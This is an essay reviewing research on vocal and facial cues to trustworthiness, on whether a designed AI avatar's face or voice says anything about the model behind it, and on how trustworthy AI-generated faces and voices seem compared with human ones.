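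Intonation has the most consistent results, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Three of the four studies used McAleer and colleagues' recordings of "hello" for at least some of their tests, so they are not independent. The fourth, a French study of the word "bonjour", also found an effect. The evidence for fast speech is weaker still, since one of the two studies supporting it used a single Japanese speaker.

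### Morphing a voice toward trust

Oosterhof and Todorov could make a face look more trustworthy by moving it along one direction in a space of face shapes. Belin, Boehme and McAleer (2017), in *The sound of trustworthiness*, did something similar with the word "hello". From the 32 men in the 2014 recordings, they took the eight who had received the highest trustworthiness ratings and the eight who had received the lowest. Software broke each recording down into components such as pitch, timing and resonance, averaged the components within each group of eight, and rebuilt them as two natural-sounding voices. They then made a series of nine voices:

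voice = *low* + *w* × (*high* − *low*)

Here *low* and *high* are the two averaged voices, and *w* rises from −0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25. The formula produces the averaged voices at 0 and 1 and blends of them in between. Below 0 and above 1, it exaggerates the difference between them, as a caricature would.

Five hundred new listeners rated the series on a scale from 0 to 500. The average rating rose almost linearly with *w* (correlation 0.99). The most exaggerated trustworthy voice scored well above the averaged one, so the researchers had not yet reached a point where further exaggeration stopped raising ratings. A control series, built the same way from randomly chosen women's voices, showed no such trend.

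The correlation of 0.99 describes nine averages, each over 500 people, and does not show complete control over the listener. In *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021) give the raw scores, which ran from 211 to 279 between the two averaged voices and from 189 to 307 between the caricatures. Even the full series covered less than a quarter of the scale. If the differences follow a bell curve, Belin and colleagues' test statistic implies that about three in four listeners rated the trustworthy averaged voice above the untrustworthy one.

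The most trusted hellos started at a high pitch, fell sharply by the middle of the word and ended on a strong rise. The least trusted were flat or rose slightly. Belin and colleagues think this contour was central, but they did not test it separately, and the voices in the series differed in many other ways. They also used only one word, although *Judgements of a speaker's personality are correlated across differing content* (Mahrholz, Belin and McAleer, 2018) found that impressions from a single word are related to impressions from a whole sentence by the same speaker.

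### Whether the voice predicts conduct

None of these experiments tested whether the speakers were trustworthy. Schild and colleagues did, in a study of 181 mostly young men in Göttingen, Germany. They measured three kinds of trustworthiness separately, because a man who repays his debts may still cheat on his partner.

For general trustworthiness, the men filled in two questionnaires, one on honesty and humility and the other on whether they would do things like pay for something they had borrowed and broken. For economic trustworthiness, they played the trust game as Player 2 for real money. Player 1 was a participant from an earlier study who could have sent up to €3. Each man decided how much he would return for every amount he might receive, and his score was the average share he returned. For trustworthiness in relationships, they reported anonymously whether they had ever been sexually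 unfaithful to a committed partner.

The men also read a passage aloud, and 95 other people listened to one sentence from it, about four seconds long. One group rated how trustworthy each man sounded, another how likely they would be to trust him with money, and another how likely he was to cheat on a partner. In the table's third column, a positive correlation means that men with higher voices received more trusting ratings.

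| Kind of trustworthiness | Pitch and actual conduct | Pitch and listeners' ratings | Ratings and actual conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General (questionnaires) | 0.07 and 0.08, not significant | −0.09, not significant | At most 0.12, not significant |
| Economic (trust game) | −0.04, not significant | −0.32 | −0.03, not significant |
| Relationships (infidelity) | Higher-pitched men had half the odds of having cheated | 0.24 for women, 0.37 for men | Women's ratings just significant, men's not |

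The economic results show that a cue can affect trust without predicting conduct. Listeners were more willing to trust deep-voiced men with money, but those men returned no more than anyone else. In the lens model's terms, pitch had a utilization of −0.32 and a validity close to zero. Listeners' ratings could draw on everything in the recording, not just pitch, but they correlated with actual returns at −0.03.

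With 181 speakers, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.03 runs from about −0.18 to 0.12, so the data are consistent with a weak link between how trustworthy a man sounded to listeners and how he behaved, but not a moderate one. The measures of conduct also seem to have worked, because men who scored higher on honesty and humility returned more money (a correlation of 0.23).

Infidelity was the exception. Among the 160 men who had been in a relationship, those whose voices were one standard deviation higher, or about 16 hertz, had half the odds of having cheated. For example, if one man had a 16% chance of having cheated, a man with a voice that much higher would have about a 9% chance. Listeners also suspected deep-voiced men more, so pitch moved their judgments in the right direction here.

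But only 25 men said they had cheated, and Schild and colleagues treated this analysis as exploratory from the start. When they added other features of the voice to the model, the estimate for pitch stayed the same but was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that women may be better than men at detecting infidelity from a voice, since only the women's ratings significantly predicted it (*p* = 0.049). But the men's ratings were related to infidelity in the same direction and nearly as strongly, so the data don't establish a difference between the sexes.

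Schild's *The Accuracy of Trustworthiness Perceptions from Male Voices* separately reports that listeners did not accurately judge general or economic trustworthiness. Its abstract gives the same numbers of speakers and listeners, so it probably isn't a second test.

*Your Cheatin’ Voice Will Tell on You* (Hughes and Harrison, 2017) provides some independent support for the result on infidelity. Listeners gave higher cheating ratings to speakers who had admitted cheating in the past. This mostly held even after the researchers altered the pitch of the voices, so pitch cannot be the only cue to cheating.

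A much larger study helps explain why infidelity might differ from honesty about money. Stern, Schild and colleagues (2021), in *Do voices carry valid information about a speaker's personality?*, pooled eleven datasets with 2,217 people and compared measured pitch with personality questionnaires. People with deeper voices described themselves as more dominant, more extraverted and more inclined to casual sex. Pitch had no clear relationship with agreeableness or conscientiousness, the two traits in the study that seem closest to trustworthiness, and none of the questionnaires measured honesty. A deep voice may therefore predict more sexual partners, and so more infidelity, without predicting how someone handles money.

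Even the relationships that Stern and colleagues found are weak. They estimate that dominance falls by 0.27 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in pitch, but they calculated the standard deviation of pitch across men and women together, and most of the variation in pitch is between the sexes. Pitch varies about a third as much among people of one sex, which reduces the effect to roughly 0.1. With sex removed, the simple correlations ranged from −0.02 for agreeableness to −0.11 for sexual behavior. The pooled data include Schild and colleagues' speakers, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

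### Voices compared with faces

A partner's face slightly influences investments even when people can see the partner's record. Knight and colleagues used a 20-round trust game to test whether a voice does too. They recorded one man with a standard southern English accent saying short phrases such as "Get ready, it's me" in a cheerful and a neutral tone. In a pilot study, listeners rated the cheerful version 5.29 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the neutral one 4.17.

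Eighty other people then played the game, each with a single partner who had one of the two voices. In every round they heard the voice, invested between 1 and 10 units and saw how much the partner returned. The partner was really a program that returned an average of 180% of the investment if it was generous and 60% if it was stingy.

| Partner's conduct | Cheerful voice | Neutral voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
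| Generous | 7.68 | 7.61 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.46 |

The numbers are average investments. Players clearly responded to the partner's conduct, but the voice made no detectable difference, either overall or as the game went on. In the opening round, before players had seen how their partner behaved, they invested 6.15 units with the cheerful voice and 5.70 with the neutral one. That difference was not statistically significant, and Knight and colleagues' Bayesian analysis was inconclusive. So their experiment is good evidence that conduct outweighs the voice, but it can't rule out that voices affect strangers.

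Knight and colleagues suggest that their two voices may not have been different enough, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The voices were 1.12 points apart on a 7-point scale, while the altered faces in Jaeger and colleagues' trust game were only 0.93 points apart and still clearly affected who received money. A more likely reason is that Jaeger and colleagues' participants saw 31 faces in turn and could compare them, whereas each of Knight and colleagues' players heard only one voice. The words spoken may also matter. In earlier experiments by Torre and colleagues, a smiling voice did attract more money, but the speakers had various accents and talked about trust and repayment.

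There is therefore stronger evidence that faces affect how others act than that voices do. Research on faces also has the advantage of meta-analyses, which found a weak link between looking trustworthy and behaving that way. For voices, the evidence on money comes mainly from Schild and colleagues' study, though its 181 speakers make it a more sensitive test than Jaeger and colleagues' 31 faces. In both fields, the clearest hints of accuracy concern sexual infidelity rather than honesty about money. Schild and colleagues recorded only men, so it is still unknown whether women who sound trustworthy return more money.

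## Can a designed face or voice tell us anything about the AI behind it?

People's faces correlate only weakly with their conduct, and the possible causes of that correlation are missing from avatars. If a designer picks a face without regard to the model, there is no reason for the face to match how the model behaves. The face can still be informative if the maker links it to the model in some other way, but competition tends to undo such links.

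### Cutting the causal links

When two things reliably go together, either one affects the other or something else affects both. For a person's face and character, the possible links are:

- Character shapes the face. Someone who is often angry may frown so much that the lines stay.
- The face shapes character. Slepian and Ames suggest that people try to deserve the trust that their looks bring them.
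- Something else shapes both. A calm childhood, for example, could leave someone both relaxed-looking and honest.

When a company trains a model and a designer picks its face from a catalog, the model's habits leave no lines on that face, and the model has no history of people trusting it for its looks. The company chooses both the model and the face, but this makes the face informative about the model only if whatever leads the company to choose a good model also leads it to choose a certain kind of face.

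An appealing face might still be weakly linked to better answers, because a user who likes it may explain her problem more fully. This effect is probably minor compared with the differences between models.

In a close human parallel, Jaeger and colleagues altered photographs of trust-game players after the players had decided how much money to return, so the changes could not reflect those decisions. An avatar's whole face is a change of this kind.

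Validity should therefore fall to about zero, but in a small market it could look much higher by chance. If five assistants compete and each maker picks a face at random, the correlation between looks and accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/√(5 − 1) = 0.5. So the pleasant-looking assistants might be more accurate this year, or less accurate. Users couldn't know which without testing the assistants, and the next round of model updates could reverse the pattern.

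### Signals that separate nobody

Makers choose faces that they hope users will trust, and perhaps the makers of good models choose different faces from the makers of bad ones. Signaling theory describes when such a choice is informative.

Donath (2011), in *Signals, cues and meaning*, distinguishes signals from other cues. She defines a cue, following the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper, as any feature of the world that can guide action. The carbon dioxide in a person's breath is a cue for mosquitoes, although nobody breathes out to attract them. A signal is a cue that exists to communicate. The resting shape of a person's mouth is mostly just a cue, while an avatar's mouth is a signal because someone chose it for its effect on users.

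The economist Michael Spence worked out when signals are informative. In an example from Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, an employer cannot tell which applicants are worth 1 to the firm and which are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but *y* units of it cost the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. Education separates the groups if it is worth getting for the more productive applicants only:

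2 − *y*\*/2 > 1 and 2 − *y*\* < 1

Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. But if education cost everyone *y*, the conditions would become 2 − *y*\* > 1 and 2 − *y*\* < 1, which contradict each other. Either both groups would study or neither would, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma.

The same reasoning applies to avatars. Suppose a user who trusts an assistant is worth $10 to its maker and one who thinks it's unreliable is worth $4, so gaining a user's trust is worth $6. A pleasant face costs any maker $1 per user. A maker could instead promise $20 to every user the assistant misleads. A reliable assistant misleads 5% of users and an unreliable one misleads 50%.

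| | Reliable assistant | Unreliable assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from trust | $6 | $6 |
| Cost of a pleasant face | $1 | $1 |
| Net gain from the face | $5 | $5 |
| Expected cost of the guarantee | $1 | $10 |
| Net gain from the guarantee | $5 | −$4 |

The reliable and unreliable makers both buy the face, but only the reliable one offers the guarantee. Macmillan's textbook section *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* gives the same explanation for product warranties, which cost more to provide for bad products because those break more often.

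Once every assistant has a pleasant face, users learn nothing from it and may value each assistant at the average of $7. A maker who drops the face could still earn less if users take a plain avatar as a bad sign. Every maker then keeps paying $1 per user for the face, and the reliable maker ends up with $6 per user instead of the $7 it would have had if nobody had used pleasant faces.

Biologists reached a similar result. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that extravagant displays such as the peacock's tail are reliable because they are a handicap. Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990) turned the idea into a mathematical model in which males differ in a quality that females cannot see. Each male chooses how much to advertise, and advertising must harm a low-quality male more, relative to what he gains from it, than it harms a high-quality one. Grafen notes that the signal would not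 work if it were harmless, "nor if it were equally costly to good and bad males."

Grafen took his model as a vindication of Zahavi, but Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026), in *A general signalling theory*, argue that he misread his own model. In their view, signals are honest because *cheating* is costly, and an honest signaler need not bear any cost. With the guarantee, for example, a maker whose assistant never misled anyone would pay nothing, and the promise would still be a good signal because an unreliable maker couldn't afford to copy it. Expensive animation is therefore a safeguard only if the face is a worse investment for a maker whose model is bad.

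Honest intentions don't solve this problem either. Fraser observes that signals can be reliable simply because both sides want the same thing, as when a lost joey calls to its mother. A hospital that builds assistants for its nurses might not want to mislead them. But if it gives the same friendly face to an accurate drug checker and an experimental diagnosis tool, the face doesn't help nurses decide which to rely on.

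### Will users stop paying attention?

Maynard-Smith and Harper (2003) argue in *Animal Signals* that most animal signals must be reliable, since animals would otherwise ignore them. By that logic, users should eventually ignore avatars' faces.

There are two reasons to doubt that users will soon learn to discount an avatar's face or voice. First, many users never find out whether the advice was right, whereas the employer in Spence's model learns how productive each worker is after hiring and adjusts wages. A tenant whom an assistant wrongly talks out of claiming her deposit may never learn that she could have had it. Second, people bring habits from a lifetime among human faces. Donath describes harmless butterflies with the warning colors of poisonous ones, and birds avoid both kinds as long as the mimics are rare. Similarly, a few uninformative avatars might not change how someone responds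 to a smile when most of the smiles she sees belong to people.

Warranting theory, which comes from research on online communication, makes the more hopeful prediction that people give more weight to information its subject cannot control. If a man describes himself as outgoing but his friends' comments suggest that he is shy, the theory predicts that readers will believe the friends. Walther and Parks applied it in 2002 to the gap between what people claim online and what they are like offline. *Warranting via Ventriloquism* quotes DeAndrea's later definition of warranting value, which is the extent to which people perceive information to be "immune to manipulation by the source it describes."

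An avatar's face should have almost no warranting value because the maker controls all of it, while an accuracy test that the maker neither ran nor paid for should have much more. But warranting value depends on what users perceive, so the theory predicts that they will discount the face only if they think about the maker's control when they judge it.

Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, tested whether a label is enough to make people discount a face. In December 2023 they showed 817 American adults portraits, some taken by professional photographers and others generated by an app from photographs of the same people. A caption credited either an AI tool or a photography company, independently of the picture's real source.

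The AI caption lowered ratings of the picture's quality by 0.15 points on a 7-point scale. Ratings of the person's trustworthiness fell by only 0.05 points on a 9-point scale, and this drop was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.27 points to a rise of 0.17, so a large drop is unlikely. In an exploratory analysis, the caption lowered both ratings among participants who said they knew little about AI, but tended to do the opposite among those who said they knew a lot.

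This is indirect evidence about avatars, because each portrait showed a real person, and participants could reasonably think that the person's character didn't depend on who had made the picture. Still, the label affected their opinion of the image much more clearly than their opinion of the person in it.

### Polish as evidence of a serious maker

A critic might reply that avatars do reveal something about their makers, because a company with more money and higher standards may build both a better model and a better avatar. Long and colleagues note that a polished portrait can suggest conscientiousness, care or status.

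An avatar's polish could tell us something about the model's reliability if both depend on the maker's resources, but the connection would be weak. Suppose those resources correlate with polish at 0.5 and with reliability at 0.4, and nothing else connects polish and reliability. If the relationships are linear, polish and reliability correlate at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is lower than either of the other correlations. If cheap tools reduce the correlation between resources and polish to 0.1, the result is 0.04.

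An expensive avatar could also distinguish reliable makers from unreliable ones when both pay the same price, if users' trust is worth more to the reliable ones. Számadó and colleagues point to a similar biological model, in which signals are honest because better signalers gain more from them. For example, if users leave an unreliable assistant once they notice its mistakes but stay with a reliable one, winning their trust might bring in $6 per user for the unreliable maker and $16 for the reliable one. Only the reliable maker would then buy an avatar that costs $10 per user, but both would buy one that costs $1.

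The price of a polished avatar is therefore crucial, and it has been falling. Long and colleagues' app produced portraits at little or no cost, and participants rated them slightly higher in quality than the professional photographs. Companies can also rent avatars from the same few suppliers. Polish may have been informative when good animation needed a studio, but it becomes less informative as the price falls. It could even become a bad sign if makers with strong test results feel less need to impress users with a face.

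This objection also applies only to polish. A well-funded maker can animate a stern face as smoothly as a kind one, so polish is no reason to trust the kind face more.

### A brand face

A face that users recognize works differently. If a bank uses the same character in all its products, bad advice from one of them could lose the bank business everywhere. Spence restricted his model to people like job applicants, who are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling. A large company is in the market every day, so its reputation can keep its signals honest, as differences in signaling costs do in his model.

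Suppose a cheaper, less accurate model would save the bank $3 million a year, and a scandal over its advice would cost $50 million. If customers have a 10% chance of discovering the problem and blaming the bank, the expected loss is $5 million, and the bank should keep the better model. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is $1 million, and the cheaper model is more profitable.

A brand face is therefore most informative about failures that users can notice and trace. It is good evidence that a bank's assistant won't get their account balance wrong, and weaker evidence that it won't steer them toward the bank's own funds. Its reliability also depends on punishing impostors. Donath gives the example of police sirens, which anyone could fit to a car but which remain fairly reliable because people fear the penalty. If a fraudster can copy the bank's character and disappear before anyone catches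 him, the face is no longer evidence that the bank is involved.

Competition can also weaken the brand's incentive. A company that is losing customers, or expects to leave the market, has less future business to protect and may cut costs while users still trust the character. The protection comes from recognition, so a cartoon owl or a logo would provide it as well as a trustworthy-looking face.

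### A voice tied to the model's uncertainty

The most direct way to make an avatar informative is to build a new causal link between the model's internal state and the avatar's face or voice. For example, a developer could have the model estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and make the voice hesitate when the estimate is low.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 80 are right. The model is confident about 70 of the 100, and 65 of those are right. Of the other 30, 15 are right. If the voice hesitates on exactly those 30, a steady tone means a 93% chance that the answer is right, and a hesitant tone means a 50% chance. If the voice were always steady, the user would know only that 80% of the answers are right overall.

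This link can be much stronger than any in a human face, but only if the model's estimates are good. Users can learn from it which answers to doubt, but not whose interests the assistant serves.

Users can't hear whether an AI's voice is linked to its actual confidence. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, contrast signals that are too costly to fake with signals that cannot be faked. A tiger's scratch marks on a tree seem to belong to the second kind, because only a big tiger can reach high up the trunk. But Donath recounts Maynard Smith and Harper's joke that the marks would stop being reliable if small tigers learned to stand on boxes. Software makes similar workarounds easy. A rival developer can give an AI a fixed, confident voice style, or add a few random hesitations to make it seem candid, with no more effort than building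 the real link would take.

If users prefer the steadier voice and can't check whether it reflects accuracy, the honest developer loses customers and has a reason to stop tying the voice to accuracy. Publishing a comparison of each assistant's tone with its accuracy over many answers could restore the penalty for faking.

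## Are AI-generated faces and voices trusted more than human ones?

If image generators produce trustworthy-looking faces by default, a company may end up with a trustworthy-looking avatar without intending to. In the best-known experiments, people trusted generated faces slightly more than photographs of real people. Other experiments found no difference, or found that people trusted the generated ones less. Much of the disagreement comes from which human faces and voices the researchers used for comparison.

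### From GANs to diffusion models

In 2022 the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid tested 400 faces from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two neural networks together. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator classifies images as generated or real. Training gradually makes the generator better at producing images that the discriminator mistakes for real photographs. Software matched each synthetic face with a similar-looking real one from a collection of Flickr portraits (*Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces*, 2022).

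The researchers asked 223 people to each rate the trustworthiness of 128 faces from 1 to 7. The synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. The gap was smaller than the one between women's faces (4.94) and men's (4.36), but it was consistent. If the differences follow a bell curve, the test statistic implies that about five in six raters gave the synthetic faces a higher average than the real ones.

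Scientific American's *Humans Find AI-Generated Faces More Trustworthy Than the Real Thing* reports that Nightingale and Farid had expected the synthetic faces to look less trustworthy, and had wondered whether distrust might help people spot fakes. When 315 other people tried to judge which of the same faces were real, they were right 48% of the time. Another group was right only 59% of the time after training.

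In 2026, Nightingale, Farid, Alexis McGuire and two other colleagues tested a newer kind of generator, the diffusion model, in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that engineers have added to its training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a written description. Neither this training nor the older kind is designed to make faces look trustworthy.

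Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes two experiments. In one, 169 people each judged whether 96 faces were real or synthetic, and they were right 58.4% of the time. In the other, new participants each rated 96 faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Real faces averaged 4.03, GAN faces 4.36 and diffusion faces 4.70.

The real and GAN faces came from the 2022 study, so this also repeated the original comparison with new raters. The gap was almost identical, at 0.33 points instead of 0.34. These GAN faces clearly do look more trustworthy than these photographs, but repeating the test on the same images provides little evidence about other images.

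Both sets also scored about 0.45 points lower than they had in 2022. The diffusion faces may have made the others look worse by comparison, or the new raters may have been less generous.

The diffusion faces were the most trusted but looked less realistic than the GAN faces. If people trusted generated faces because they mistook them for real people, the most realistic ones should have been trusted most. McGuire suggests that different psychological mechanisms may drive judgments of realism and trustworthiness. This distinction matters for avatars because their users often know that the face is artificial. However, people still mistook many of the diffusion faces for real ones, so the experiment doesn't show how people rate a face that they know is generated.

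Studies also differ on how real AI-generated faces look. The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) reports that these faces can look more authentic than photographs, especially to older adults. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, participants classified a face as real more often when it was real than when a diffusion model had generated it.

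### Are generated faces trusted because they are average?

Nightingale and Farid suggested that synthetic faces seem trustworthy because they are close to average. This is plausible, since people tend to trust typical faces, and a GAN is best at generating such faces because they are the most common in its training photographs.

Ivory and Nightingale, in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested the idea on the 1,200 faces from McGuire's study. Software located 478 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, after adjusting for position, size and rotation. The researchers then averaged the points across the real faces in each of eight groups (men and women who were Black, East Asian, South Asian or White). They counted a face as more average the closer its points were to its group's average.

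The synthetic faces were about half a standard deviation more average than the real ones, but more average faces weren't reliably more trusted. Ivory and Nightingale looked for a trend in 24 sets of faces, one for each combination of the eight groups and three sources. More average faces were significantly more trusted in ten sets and significantly less trusted in one, real East Asian men. The other 13 sets showed no significant trend.

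Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the trust gap averageness could explain. Across all 24 sets, a face that was one standard deviation more average scored about 0.18 points higher for trustworthiness. For the GAN faces, this gives:

0.5 standard deviations × 0.18 points ≈ 0.09 points

The overall trend between averageness and trust explains about a quarter of the 0.33-point trust gap between GAN faces and real ones. The trend was steeper among GAN faces, at 0.29 points on average, but that would still explain less than half of the gap. For diffusion faces, the overall trend explains only about 0.08 of a 0.67-point gap. Averageness also can't explain why people trusted diffusion faces more than GAN faces, because the two were about equally average.

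This measure covers only the shape of a face, so faces could still look average in ways it misses, such as smooth skin and even lighting. But when participants in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* judged distinctiveness by eye, they found diffusion faces slightly more distinctive than real ones. Averageness may be part of the explanation for some GAN faces, but it is a poor explanation for faces from newer generators.

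### Smiles, stock photographs and good looks

Smiling faces look more trustworthy, but smiles can't explain the GAN faces' advantage in the 2022 study unless the synthetic smiles were broader or warmer. In that study, 58.8% of the synthetic faces smiled, compared with 65.5% of the real ones, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*. Smiles could still contribute to the diffusion faces' larger advantage, since the 2022 count didn't cover those faces and Ivory and Nightingale's analysis didn't include expressions.

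The training data may matter more. McGuire and colleagues made their diffusion faces with Adobe Firefly, which was trained on Adobe's stock photographs and openly licensed images. Stock photographers choose models, lighting and expressions that will appeal to buyers. The real faces came from Flickr, where people upload all kinds of pictures. Some of the 0.67-point gap may therefore come from the stock-photo style, in which case real stock photographs would also score higher than Flickr portraits. This explanation is less likely for the GAN faces, because the standard StyleGAN2 face model was trained on the same Flickr collection.

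The researchers also screened out images with obvious signs of being synthetic, so the ratings describe only each generator's better output. That makes sense in a study of convincing fakes, and an avatar's maker would do the same.

Generated faces can also be unusually good-looking. For an experiment on job candidates, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) used eight AI faces that earlier raters had found especially attractive. These faces averaged 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 2.99 for the real faces, but they had mixed effects on how participants evaluated the candidates.

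The clearer effect was on later ratings of real candidates. Participants who had seen the AI faces rated these candidates as less trustworthy than participants who had seen only real faces did. A similar effect could also explain some of the generated faces' advantage in the studies by Nightingale, Farid and McGuire. Their participants rated real and generated faces in the same session, so the real faces may have looked less trustworthy by comparison.

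### The same people, photographed and generated

Comparing real and generated pictures of the same person removes many of these differences. Long and colleagues did this in their study of AI captions. They chose 12 people who appeared in stock photographs and gave at least eight pictures of each to Remini, an app that trains a model on someone's face and generates new portraits. They then picked generated portraits that roughly matched a real photograph in composition and expression. Each participant rated three people and saw either only photographs or only generated portraits.

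Participants thought the generated portraits were slightly better pictures, but rated them only 0.12 points more trustworthy on a 9-point scale, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: −0.11 to 0.34). On the same scale, the GAN advantage in McGuire's study would be about 0.44 points and the diffusion advantage about 0.89, so Long and colleagues' data are hard to reconcile with an effect of either size.

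The two studies address different questions, though, because Remini had to keep each person recognizable, while StyleGAN2 and Firefly invented people. Together, the results suggest that generating a picture of someone adds little trust by itself, and that the advantage comes mainly from which faces the generators invent or from how ordinary the comparison photographs are. Many avatars have invented faces, so McGuire's comparison is more relevant to them, but Long and colleagues' portraits are closer to an avatar modeled on a real actor.

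### Faces that look artificial

Faces made with older computer graphics can be trusted less than real ones. In *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults*, Alberts and Castel (2025) showed 36 faces with neutral expressions to 96 students and 96 older adults. Half were photographs, and half were artificial faces that earlier researchers had made from photographs with FaceGen, a 3D face-modeling program.

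The students rated the real faces 4.97 on average and the artificial ones 3.83, on a scale from 0 to 10. The older adults' averages were 5.39 and 5.14, a difference that was not statistically significant. These averages combine ratings from before and after a memory task that linked some of the faces to scams at random, so the task shouldn't favor real faces.

The students preferred real faces by about as much, as a share of the scale, as participants in McGuire's study preferred diffusion faces. The most obvious difference between the studies is the technology, since FaceGen's faces look like computer graphics. Alberts and Castel cite a theory that people treat such faces as belonging to an outside group. So this study is evidence about how people react to visibly artificial characters, but not about how they judge faces from a modern image generator.

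The difference between age groups is also uncertain, because age may not be the only reason for it. The students came from one university and took part for course credit, while the older adults were paid volunteers from an online platform.

### Telling people that a face is artificial

Most of these participants weren't told where each face they rated came from. Avatar users often do know, and some laws now require labels on AI-generated content. Alberts and Castel cite a 2023 study by Liefooghe and colleagues, in which the label alone made people trust faces marked as artificial less than faces marked as real. However, Long and colleagues' AI caption had no clear effect on how trustworthy the person seemed.

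The wording could explain this. Long and colleagues stated in their caption that the AI tool had worked from real photos of the person, whereas labeling a face artificial suggests that there is nobody to judge. Avatars with invented faces are more like the second case.

Seeing labeled and unlabeled items side by side may also matter. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with human-written Airbnb profiles. Participants trusted profiles less when they thought AI had written them, but only if they believed the set contained both AI and human profiles. In Long and colleagues' study, each participant saw only one kind of caption, which gave them less reason to compare.

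Mitrevska and colleagues examined whether labels change how people process a face or only what they say about it. They showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces with a true label, a false label or none, and recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Brain responses did not clearly differ between real and generated faces, but they did vary with the label. Faces with a false label drew a stronger response of a kind that researchers associate with reconsidering a first interpretation. The team had chosen AI faces that people in an earlier test recognized as AI, so participants may have noticed when a label was wrong.

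This experiment didn't measure trust, but earlier work by Eiserbeck and colleagues suggests how a label could affect it. They showed people real photographs and described some of them as AI-generated. The usual early emotional response to a smile largely disappeared when people believed the face was AI-generated, while their response to angry faces did not change. A smile is one of the strongest trust cues, so an avatar's smile may build less trust when users have in mind that it is artificial.

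### Avatars that stand in for a speaker

Trust can also fall when software changes how a real person looks on video. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,000 participants in total. Each participant watched six videos of people telling a true or false story about someone they knew. Some videos were unaltered, some smoothed the speaker's skin and added a virtual background, and some replaced the speaker with an animated character from Microsoft Teams.

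Participants trusted the speakers in the altered videos less and were less confident in their own judgments. The effect was strongest in the second experiment, where each participant saw a mix of video types. But participants were no worse at telling truth from lies, and they were no more likely to accuse the speakers in the altered videos of lying.

That result fits earlier research, in which people detected lies only about 54% of the time. If faces reveal little about whether someone is lying, hiding the face shouldn't reduce accuracy much. Trust fell anyway, so people were reacting to the altered image without learning anything more about the speaker's honesty.

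The result does not carry over directly to AI assistants with photorealistic faces, because the characters were visibly animated and each stood in for a human whom the viewer might otherwise have seen. A user may wonder why a colleague chose a cartoon instead of showing their own face, but would not have that reason to distrust an AI assistant, which has no other face to show.

### Voices

Generated voices can now sound as real as human ones. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes a 2025 study, co-led by Nadine Lavan, that compared human recordings with AI clones of particular people and with voices from a large voice model that had no human original. Listeners found it hard to tell the clones from the recordings. Unlike some AI faces, the AI voices did not seem more real than human ones. Both kinds of AI voice sounded more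 dominant than the human voices, and some also sounded more trustworthy.

In *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann show that how human voices compare with synthetic ones depends heavily on whether the human speakers are trying to sound trustworthy. They recorded six people in the UK, a man and a woman from each of three ethnic groups (White, Black and South Asian). Each person read three short sentences, such as "You may bring a friend with you", first in a natural tone and then while trying to sound trustworthy. The researchers generated the same sentences with six voices from Narakeet, a commercial text-to-speech service, on its default settings. Then 180 listeners rated how trustworthy every recording sounded, from 1 to 7.

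When the human speakers used their natural tone, the synthetic voices scored about 0.92 points higher. The gap was about 0.5 points for the White speakers, 1.0 for the South Asian speakers and 1.3 for the Black speakers. The overall gap is larger than either study of generated faces found.

Asking the human speakers to sound trustworthy raised their ratings by about 0.97 points, enough to close the gap with the synthetic voices. Overall, there was no significant difference between these recordings and the synthetic voices (*p* = 0.35), and only the White speakers clearly scored higher. The detailed results therefore don't support the general claim in the study's abstract that these recordings beat the synthetic voices.

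So the synthetic voices sounded about as trustworthy as ordinary people who were making an effort. Companies that sell voices have good reason to make them pleasant by default, while a person reading an odd sentence aloud for a researcher has no such reason. The human speakers also recorded themselves at home on their own microphones, which could have made them sound worse. The 180 listeners were enough, but six voices of each kind are too few to show that synthetic voices in general have an advantage.

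### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different scales, so the table shows each gap as a percentage of its scale's full range. A plus sign means that people rated the generated version more trustworthy.

| Generated version | Human version | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN2 faces, 2022 | Flickr portraits of other people | +6% |
| The same StyleGAN2 faces, 2026 | The same Flickr portraits | +6% |
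| Firefly faces | The same Flickr portraits | +11% |
| Remini portraits | Stock photographs of the same people | +1%, not significant |
| FaceGen faces, rated by students | Photographs with neutral expressions | −11% |
| FaceGen faces, rated by older adults | Photographs with neutral expressions | −3%, not significant |
| Narakeet voices | People speaking naturally | +15% |
| Narakeet voices | People trying to sound trustworthy | −1%, not significant |

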